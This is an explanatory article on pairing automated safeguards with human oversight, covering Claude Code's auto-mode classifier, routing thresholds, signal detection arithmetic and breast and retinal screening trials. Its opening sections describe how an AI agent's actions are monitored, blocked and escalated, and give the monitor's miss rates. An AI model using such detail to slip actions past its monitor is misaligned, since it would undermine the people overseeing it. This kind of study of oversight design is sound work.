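# Combining automated safeguards with human oversight

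## What the two kinds of check are and how they can be combined

Organisations that run risky systems mostly guard them with automated safeguards and human oversight. An automated safeguard is a machine check that can block, flag or clear a case without a person. It may be a classifier that sorts cases into harmful and harmless, a fixed rule, or a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. In human oversight, people review, approve, stop or audit what the system does. Many fields use both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the examples of banks that look for money laundering, platforms that moderate posts, and companies that make DNA to order. The DNA companies use software to compare each order with lists of prohibited pathogen sequences, and staff then review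 the near matches.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses both kinds of check. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its original mode it asks the user to approve each step. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier gives most of the approvals. By August, Anthropic had made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

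Anthropic's engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the steps. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because people can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first stage flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,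 the agent stops and the user takes over.

This system illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The classifier is a filter, an automated safeguard that decides which cases people see, and the remaining cases are those it leaves for people to settle. Handing over to the user after the third block is escalation, in which the machine passes a case to a person under a condition the designers stated in advance. A miss is a harmful command that the classifier lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it stops. Anthropic built the mode because of approval fatigue, the decline of careful review into habitual approval as requests pile up.

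Human oversight is harder to define, because a person who clicks "approve" may not be overseeing anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and the means to intervene. Oversight succeeds, on this definition, if harm becomes rarer or milder. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, where people study many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. A Claude Code user who stops a command is doing real-time oversight, and engineers who measure the classifier's error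 rates and retune it are doing systemic oversight.

### Five arrangements

Given one machine check and one person, there are five basic ways to put them together.

- The machine goes first and people look at what it flags. DNA screening works like this. So did a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving company, which Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes: a small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person over a chat program.
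- The machine goes first and people look at what it passes. Its blocks stand, and people check the rest. Auto mode comes close to this when agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning.
- People go first and the machine second. A radiologist can read a set of breast X-rays alone, then look at the marks that a detection program has put on the same films, and then revise the judgement. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, judged that this order better protects the reader from bias by the machine, though showing the reader films and marks together seemed to them faster.
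- Both check every case. They may give separate verdicts, which a rule then combines, or the person may see the machine's verdict next to the evidence and decide. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, call these the parallel and the tandem structure. They cite an earlier result that tandem is never worse, provided that everyone makes the best possible use of the information. That is a large proviso.
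- The machine decides alone and people audit samples afterwards. An audit comes too late for the case in hand, but it can show how often the machine errs and lead to a better one. Auditors can also plant seeded cases, whose right answer they already know, to measure detection.

Real systems combine the two kinds of check, commonly by routing, in which a rule sends each case to the machine or to a person. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) develop a version with two cut-offs on the classifier's score. In a safety setting, the machine would clear cases below the lower cut-off and block those above the upper one, and people would review the cases in between. The rule relies on calibration, meaning that the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95% of cases with a score of 0.95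 should be harmful. Muric and Minton also assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, which simplifies the mathematics but isn't true of any reviewer.

### The arithmetic of two layers

The choice of arrangement can matter more than the quality of either check. Suppose the machine misses 10% of harmful cases and the person misses 20%, and suppose the two sets of misses are independent. If either of them can stop a case, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

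0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

Now let people see only what the machine flags, and let a case stop only if they confirm the flag. A harmful case gets through if the machine misses it, and also if the machine catches it and the person then waves it on:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, or 28%.

The same machine and the same person now miss fourteen times as much, and the pair does worse than either would alone.

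The reason to choose the second arrangement is that it causes fewer false alarms. If we also assume that the machine wrongly stops 5% of harmless cases and the person 10%, again independently, the system stops 14.5% of harmless cases (about one in seven) when either can stop a case, and 0.5% when both must agree. The table shows the results of each arrangement for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

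| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped | Cases the person reviews | Harmful cases among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Person confirms what the machine flags | 28% | 0.5% | 585 | 90 |
| Person reviews what the machine passes | 2% | 14.5% | 9,415 | 10 |
| Person first, then machine on what the person passes | 2% | 14.5% | 10,000 | 100 |
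| Both on every case, either can stop it | 2% | 14.5% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Machine alone, person audits 200 at random | 10% | 5% | 200 | 2 |

Prevalence is the share of harmful cases among those a reviewer sees, and the filter determines it. About one in seven flagged cases is harmful, compared with about one in 940 of the cases the machine passed. The 2% in the table holds only if a person reviewing passed cases stays as alert as one reviewing flags, which is doubtful. The audit has a different weakness, which is that a random sample of 200 has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of the machine's ten misses.

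The 2% figure also assumes that noticing a problem is enough to stop the case. Strigini and colleagues point out that a radiologist must first notice a suspicious feature and then judge it correctly, and that the program helps only with the noticing. If the radiologist misjudges 10% of the cancers that either they or the program noticed, the system's miss rate rises from 2% to 11.8%, and a better detection program would reduce it only slightly.

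Independence is the assumption that fails most often. Say that the person still misses 20% of harmful cases overall but misses 60% of those that the machine missed. Then the either-can-stop arrangement lets through 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, three times the earlier figure. (The confirm-the-flag arrangement improves slightly, from 28% to 24%, because more of the two checks' misses now fall on the same cases.) Strigini and colleagues write the general rule as

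joint miss rate = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cases. Here it is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. It can also be negative, if the machine happens to be good at exactly the cases that people find hard, and then a mediocre machine may be worth more to its user than a better one with the user's own blind spots.

Misses by the automated check and the human can become linked in two ways. First, some cases are harder for both. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, showed that engineered systems with backup components should be expected to be less reliable than independence predicts whenever the chance of failure varies with the conditions. Second, an operator may fail to react because the computer raised no alarm, which Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's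 decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, treat as a recognised result of relying on the machine too much. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of monitoring, including manual review, because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated". How much the combination helps depends a good deal on how decorrelated those failures are.

Anthropic has published counts that allow a rough check of whether people and a classifier miss dangerous commands independently. It paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, making it a seeded case. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked 6, which means that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. If the misses were independent,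 both would have missed about 100, close to the actual number, but people stopped only about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, against 15% of those it caught. If these testers had been able to stop commands that the classifier passed, misses would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. This is a company's test of its own product, on paid testers with no codebase of their own at stake, and the 5% figure is based on only six commands. The testers were also answering ordinary permission prompts, so the figures are evidence about whether people and the classifier find the same commands hard to catch, but not about how filtering the prompts would affect people's attention.

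### Sensitivity and threshold

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a check that blocks everything misses nothing. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s, separates two properties of any check. Sensitivity is how well the check can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and the decision threshold is how much evidence of harm it requires before it stops a case. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to the oversight of AI. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, without improving sensitivity. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful cases are. The rarer they are, the more evidence the check should require.

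The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases the check catches, or one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a share into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the check cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The machine in the example catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 5% of harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. The person's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

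The same formula gives 3.1 when either check can stop a case and 3.2 when both must agree to stop it. So the pair separates harmful cases from harmless ones about equally well under either arrangement, and only a little better than the machine alone. Nearly all the difference between 2% and 28% comes from where the threshold falls.

Auto mode uses a version of this, with a second machine stage doing the confirming. According to Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone misses 6.6% of harmful actions and stops 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage raises misses to 17% and cuts false alarms to 0.4%. The change is mainly a higher threshold for stopping an action, though d′ also rises, from about 2.9 to 3.6. These d′ values are rough because the miss rates come from 52 real overreaching actions and the false alarm rates from a separate set of 10,000 ordinary ones.

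Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a person can gain from a machine that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm". If each has a d′ of 1, the two together reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they reach 2.06, so the person adds very little. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the two draw on unrelated information and that the person gives the alarm exactly the weight it deserves. Someone who trusts a poor aid too much can do worse than they would have alone, and someone who overrides a good aid can make the pair do worse than the machine alone. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the machine when one's own judgement would have been better. Complementarity means that person and machine together do better than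 either alone.

### Where the two checks compete

Automated and human checks compete most obviously for reviewers' attention. False alarms use up reviewers' limited time, and a filter may make people less careful with the cases it leaves to them.

Combining the two kinds of check also requires deciding which prevails when the automated check and the person disagree. In auto mode, a user's clear instruction can authorize many actions, but the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

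The effect on practice is the slowest of the three to appear. People keep a skill by using it, so when a machine handles the ordinary cases, people lose the practice they would need for the unusual ones.

There are four main views on how to divide the work, and they weigh these conflicts differently. The first is that machines should settle the clear cases and people the doubtful ones, so that people spend their limited attention where it can change the result. The second is that people should judge every case with help from machines, because otherwise nobody would see the mistakes a filter makes confidently. The third, now common among builders of coding agents, is that machines should check single actions while people review plans and exceptions, which they seem to review more carefully. The fourth is that people should keep doing enough of the checking themselves to be able to take over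 when the machine fails.

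## The view that machines should settle clear cases and people the doubtful ones

The argument for routing starts from a shortage of human attention. Most fields that screen for harm have more cases than people can study carefully, and most of those cases are harmless. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, put the share of chest X-rays that show disease at between 1% and 20%, so a radiologist who reads them all spends most of the day on healthy lungs. A review improves the outcome only when the machine would have been wrong and the person is right. Reviewing a case that the machine is nearly certain to get right therefore adds almost nothing, and the reviewer could have spent that time on a case where the machine was close to guessing.

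Supporters of routing need to believe only that the machine's score shows which of its decisions are reliable, not that machines judge better than people. Most of the dispute about routing is about whether the score does show this.

### Where to put the two thresholds

With two thresholds, the machine clears low-scoring cases, blocks high-scoring ones and leaves those in between to people. Where the thresholds belong follows from comparing two costs. Let m be the chance that the machine decides a case wrongly, h the chance that a person would, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of one review. Leaving the case to the machine costs m × L on average, and sending it to a person costs h × L + c. So review pays when

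(m − h) × L > c.

If an error causes a loss of 1,000, a review costs 5 and the human error rate is 5%, review is worthwhile once the machine's error rate exceeds 5.5%. This threshold is the human error rate plus the review cost as a share of the loss, which is 0.5%. A review that costs 5 prevents an average loss of 2 when the machine's error rate is 5.2%, and 50 when it is 10%.

If the classifier's score is calibrated, it gives m directly. A machine that clears a case with a score of 0.03 has a 3% chance of being wrong, and one that blocks a case with a score of 0.97 has the same chance. The thresholds in this example are therefore 0.055 and 0.945.

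That symmetry disappears when misses do more harm than false alarms, as they usually do. Suppose we still score the harm of a miss at 1,000 but score the harm of wrongly blocking a harmless case at only 50. The same comparison then gives thresholds of about 0.008 and 0.44. The machine should clear a case alone only when the case is more than 99% likely to be harmless, but it may block some cases that are slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

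Raising the stakes changes less than one might expect. With a loss of 100,000 for either kind of error, the point at which review pays falls only from 5.5% to 5.005%. A reviewer who errs 5% of the time can't improve on a machine that errs less often, however much is at stake. (This assumes that the person's decision replaces the machine's. If either of them can stop a case, a weaker reviewer can still catch something, at the price of more false alarms.)

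Besides wages, the cost c includes the loss that reviewing another case would have prevented, because when the queue is full, reviewing one case means neglecting another. Muric and Minton therefore start from a review budget and look for the pair of thresholds that does best within it. If the goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, a perfect reviewer adds most at a score of 0.5, so the budget should go to the cases nearest 0.5. Other goals move the review band. Many engineers use F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful cases caught (recall). The best single cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the system can reach. If a system can reach 0.8, its best cut-off is 0.4, and the most useful reviews are of cases scored near 0.4.

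Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases under 900 pairs of thresholds and found diminishing returns from human review throughout. When scores were split evenly between confident positives and confident negatives, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall climbed more slowly. An organisation mainly worried about misses therefore has reason to review more cases than an organisation mainly worried about false alarms.

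Muric and Minton then applied the method to their own system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The system reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to people, and close to 0.99 with fewer than 5%. These figures deserve less weight than measured ones, because Muric and Minton had no correct answers to check against. They calculated the F1 from the system's own scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect.

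### Whose doubt should count

A routing rule can depend on the machine's confidence alone, or also on how well the person would do. In the first approach, called selective prediction, the classifier answers when it is confident and abstains otherwise. According to Muric and Minton, El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised this as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that determines whether to release the prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv later found that a neural network's ordinary confidence output works fairly well as the second function.

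Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag developed, trains the classifier and the routing rule together, using examples of human experts' decisions. Training them together matters when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. Suppose there is time to review only one of two cases, with the same losses and costs as before. On case A the machine errs 20% of the time and the person 5%. On case B the machine errs 40% of the time and the person 38%. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty sends B to review, for a gain of 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 15. A rule that compares the machine's error rate with the person's sends A, for a gain of 0.15 × 1,000 − 5 = 145.

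The comparison requires a good estimate of h for each kind of case, which is hard to get because an organisation has to collect human decisions on the same cases the machine sees, and do so again as staff and cases change. Human error may be much higher on doubtful cases than on average, a possibility that experiments on fact-checking have examined. It can also rise when harmful cases become rare in the review queue (the low-prevalence effect). If people err on 30% of the doubtful cases, review is worthwhile only where the machine errs on more than 30.5%, and much of the middle band isn't worth sending to them.

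People can also decide in advance which cases a model should handle. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules identifying comments on which they would trust a model that detects toxic language. The model could act only on comments that matched a rule. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, this combination beat both the model alone and keyword rules without a model. When the training data came from elsewhere and the model suited the task poorly, the rules still made it more precise, but the combination did not beat keyword rules alone.

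### Testing the cases that nobody will review

Both the cost formula and the budget method depend on reliable scores. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to set thresholds without assuming that the scores are reliable. One AI model drafts an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores it and returns it for revision, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the passing score and the maximum number of rounds. Answers that pass are released without human review, and the remaining tasks go to human experts.

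Before deployment, the organisation runs this workflow on pilot tasks, and experts mark the passing answers right or wrong. For each candidate rule, the method then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were 5%, the most the organisation will tolerate. It approves the rule only if that probability is very small, and the standard is stricter when there are many candidates, since one of them might look good by luck. It then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule qualifies, every task goes to an expert. With the settings Cho and Sun used, the method guarantees at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose released answers are wrong more than 5% of the time.

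This takes many expert judgements. Even for a single rule chosen in advance, experts would need to check 45 answers and find no errors, because a rule with a 5% error rate still has about a 10% chance of producing 45 correct answers in a row (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). Each error they find lengthens the test, as does each additional rule under consideration.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with 30 candidate rules. Even after ten rounds, about 11% of the answers were wrong. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method released 2.5% of answers on average, because in 27 of 30 repetitions it approved nothing. With 5,000, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The AI models were the same throughout, and the method nearly always chose the same rule, which required the verifier's top score. It released more answers because the extra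 4,000 evaluations supplied enough evidence to use that rule.

The same test included a simpler rule that skips the experts and releases any answer that gets several high scores in a row. Versions that released 77% to 87% of answers had error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%, all above the limit. Versions that required repeated perfect scores stayed within the limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

The number of evaluations needed to approve a rule grows with the inverse square of the margin between its true error rate and the tolerated one, so halving the margin quadruples the number. In a simulation, Cho and Sun needed 600 evaluations with a margin of five percentage points and 16,300 with a margin of one. They also prove that no other method can avoid this relationship. On a harder set of questions, the best rule had a measured error rate of only 1.5%, but 800 evaluations were not enough to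 approve it at the 5% tolerance in any of the 30 repetitions.

Applying this to safety requires some caution. Cho and Sun used benchmark answers, which they corrected themselves, in place of real expert judgements. The guarantee also stops holding if the models or the mix of tasks change. And it limits only the average error among released cases, which gives little protection when harm is rare. If 1% of cases are harmful, a filter that cleared everything would meet a 5% tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1% would be more useful, but by the same arithmetic the experts would have to check 2,302 cleared cases and find no errors.

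### The MASAI trial

A trial in breast screening provides evidence on this view. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Researchers in southwest Sweden therefore tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, their MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

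Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then turned on the system's marks showing suspicious areas. They also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

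The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. Sensitivity, which signal detection theory calls the hit rate, is the share of cancers that screening catches. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

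| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

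The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit of AI support. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers may have been found one screening round early, and some may never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra detections mattered clinically, because they were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and because low-grade tumours confined to the ducts did not increase.

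A radiologist still read every examination in the trial, and the machine only decided whether there would be a second reading. It also gave the radiologists scores and marks that the other group lacked, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of that help. The trial supports letting a machine choose between one reader and two, but it doesn't test what happens when a machine clears a case and nobody reads it.

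Lång and colleagues cite earlier retrospective studies with the same version of the system, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening were in examinations that scored 10. These data suggest that screening would have missed the other 10% to 13% if nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. A more cautious threshold misses fewer cancers but reduces the workload less. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a retrospective study in which leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer.

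### When nobody reads what the machine clears

Evidence on letting machines clear images that no radiologist reads is weaker than the evidence from MASAI. Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of systems that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal without a radiologist. The systems cleared between 15% and 99.8% of images and caught between 67% and 99.9% of the abnormal ones. The system that cleared 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal images. These results give reasons to doubt the review's conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical use. Vasilev and colleagues also rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias.

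Only one large study took place under real working conditions, and its lead author also led the review. The study reports a sensitivity of 99.9% on 575,549 images, of which the system cleared 55% as normal. The review's figures imply that the other 45% were all abnormal and that the system raised no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the review's own estimate that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease.

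*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly the downside of letting a machine clear cases that no person reads. The study used 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had graded every image without AI. Park and colleagues then calculated what each specialist would have found if a commercial AI system had removed the images it judged negative. They checked each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed.

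| Disease | Images a specialist still reads | Sensitivity when specialists read everything | Sensitivity when cleared images go unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Age-related macular degeneration (damage to the central retina) | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

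This design could only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, because a diseased eye counts as detected only if the machine flags it and the specialist then confirms the disease. For vein occlusion, the workflow lost no detections and cut reading by 88%. For diabetic retinopathy, it lost about 3.6% of the cases that specialists had caught, even though the system's threshold was meant to catch 99% of disease on the separate set of images used to choose it. A threshold that is safe on one set of images may be less safe on another.

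Lowering the threshold helped with diabetic retinopathy but hardly at all with macular degeneration. When Park and colleagues used a setting meant to catch 99.5% of cases, the loss of sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy shrank from about three percentage points to one, and specialists had to read only 8% to 9% of images. For macular degeneration, the share they had to read rose to 18% to 22%, with little gain in sensitivity. This is the pattern to expect if the machine misses some cases with high confidence, scoring them far below any threshold that would still save work.

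Park and colleagues looked at 12 diseased images that the system had cleared for all three diseases, and several showed unusual rather than faint signs of disease. One showed advanced diabetic disease with new scar tissue and blood vessels, and another had scars from earlier laser treatment. Three that specialists had labelled as macular degeneration showed damage linked to severe short-sightedness, for which the grading form had no category. Park and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss to such mismatches between the labels and what the system was built to detect. That may be fair to the software, but the system still missed these patients' disease. A specialist could have noticed that something was wrong, but under this workflow no specialist sees the images the system clears.

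The study was a simulation at one referral hospital, and VUNO, which makes the software, is among the affiliations. Leaving out disputed images removed up to 11.6% of the cases for macular degeneration, probably including many of the hardest, which may make the workflow look safer than it is. The specialists read a full workload of mostly healthy eyes, and nobody knows whether they would do better or worse with a short queue of flagged images.

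Park and colleagues suggest having specialists review borderline images among those the machine clears. This would catch missed cases just below the threshold, but not those the machine clears with confidence, because their scores are far from the threshold. Finding those requires people to review some images whose scores give no reason for doubt.

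## The view that people should judge every case with machine help

The simplest remedy for confident mistakes like those of the Seoul software is to have a person judge every case and use the machine only as an adviser. This depends less on trustworthy scores than routing does, because in routing the machine's decision on a clear case is final. An adviser with badly calibrated scores can still be useful, since a wrong suggestion does harm only if a person accepts it. Having two checks also sharply reduces misses, as long as the person and the machine err independently and either can flag a case.

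Supporters also argue that responsibility stays clear when a person judges every case. If a radiologist reads each image, an identifiable person makes the decision with the evidence in front of them, and can return to the image later to learn what they overlooked. When a router clears a harmful case, the only human decision behind it is a threshold that people chose months earlier, which may have been reasonable on average.

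The price is that every case takes up a person's time. The arrangement saves labour only where one reader with a machine can replace two readers without one, or where the machine makes each reading faster. (A radiologist read every examination in the MASAI trial too, so its results support this view at least as much as they support routing.)

### The record of computer-aided detection

Breast screening has tested the idea for longer than almost any other field. In computer-aided detection, a program marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a radiologist evaluates them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such program in 1998, and radiologists later used the technology for almost three-quarters of American screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician. The FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the marks, and they must not disregard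 a finding of their own because the program left it unmarked, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

Early results looked good. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, which the same review describes, radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 49 after seeing the marks, a gain of 19.5%. The share of women they recalled for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

A British trial then tested whether one reader with the program could match two readers without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes the trial, which enrolled 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both ways. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that the single reader with the program found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. This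 is probably the best evidence for the older programs, though it doesn't show how the same single reader would have done without the program.

Results in ordinary American practice were less encouraging. NEJM Clinician describes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. At the 25 centres that adopted computer-aided detection, sensitivity did not change, but the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that other large studies also found little benefit, at an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year.

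The number of false marks explains much of this. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test with 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers screening had missed. The program placed an average of 2.8 marks per case. It marked the site of 16 of the 31 cancers, but also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At 2.8 marks per case, the program would place about 2,800 marks for every 1,000 women, nearly all of them false. Radiologists learn to dismiss marks under these conditions, and in one study they rejected 97.4% of them. This habit keeps false alarms down, but also makes it easier to dismiss the rare correct mark.

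This problem was hard to see in test sets because they contained so many cancers. With the marks, the 19 radiologists in the 120-case test identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, compared with 32% without them. They also recalled healthy women more often, in 24% of readings instead of 17%. Among 1,000 women of whom four have cancer, these differences would mean 0.4 more cancers found and about 70 more healthy women recalled. The 0.4 is a generous estimate, because the test used cancers that radiologists had already missed once, and marks can add less when a cancer is easy to see.

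False marks are only part of the explanation, because readers also rely on the machine when it is wrong. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a consistent pattern in which misses and false alarms both increase when the program fails. A reader who assumes that an unmarked area is clear does not look at it again, and may also look less carefully the first time.

### When to show the marks

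Marks shown alongside the image can direct the search from the start, and Kunar ran two experiments to test whether a different order works better. Each had 20 participants, mostly students aged about 19 with no experience of mammograms. After training on 12 examples, they judged 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had copied onto a healthy mammogram. She also controlled the machine's errors, so that 60 of the 100 cancers had a mark in the right place, 20 had a mark elsewhere on the image and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the 900 healthy images had a false mark.

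The first experiment compared showing the marks immediately with showing them on request. In the on-request condition, participants searched the image, gave an answer, and could then ask to see the marks before answering again. They asked on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared immediately (32% versus 26%), but raised false alarms on fewer healthy images (17% versus 30%).

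Both differences arise because people who don't look at the marks get neither their benefits nor their harms. I think the result about when people asked is more worrying.

They did so on 40% of images with a cancer and 35% of images without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They seem not to have known which images they needed help with, and an optional check depends on people knowing that.

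Earlier studies had favoured showing the machine's marks on request. Kunar points out that one of them used a set with many cancers, and that another awarded points for good results, which may have encouraged people to consult the machine more often.

In the second experiment, participants again answered first, but then always saw the marks and answered a second time. They missed 21% of cancers, against 29% when the marks appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. Where the program had left the cancer unmarked, the timing of the marks made no significant difference. Where the mark was right, showing it late raised misses from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" tended to keep that answer.

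The experiment may have overcounted successes, because participants said only whether a cancer was present and did not point to it. Someone who answered "cancer" because of a misplaced mark got credit for finding a cancer they may never have noticed. Kunar acknowledges this ambiguity, which affects the images that produced the gain. She explains the gain by suggesting that people trusted the machine to have found something they had missed. If so, some of the extra correct answers would have come from trusting a misplaced mark rather than from seeing the cancer. But that kind of trust should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with marks, and it didn't.

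In the second experiment, participants also spent only about 1.3 seconds on their first answer and half a second on their second, so most of them can't have searched the image again. 10% of the images showed cancer, roughly 30 times the rate in real screening. The experiments are decent evidence that order matters, but they only weakly indicate how much it would matter to a radiologist.

### Readers who expect a later check

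The obvious objection to having the person search first is that people may search less carefully when they know a machine will check after them. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this on 52 people without medical expertise and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. Each person searched 100 artificial images for clusters of small calcium deposits, both when they expected the computer to add marks later and when they did not. When they expected marks, their eyes covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared.

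Searching less thoroughly did not clearly make participants miss more targets. They found more of the targets that the program marked, and their detection of unmarked targets did not differ significantly with and without the program. An experiment of this size could still have missed a small decline.

Kunar's second experiment compared late marks with early marks, whereas Du-Crow and colleagues compared late marks with no marks. Kunar takes her experiment as evidence against the objection, but late marks may well be better than early ones even if readers search less thoroughly than they would alone. Having the person search first prevents a particular mark from steering the search, but people can still rely on a machine to look next.

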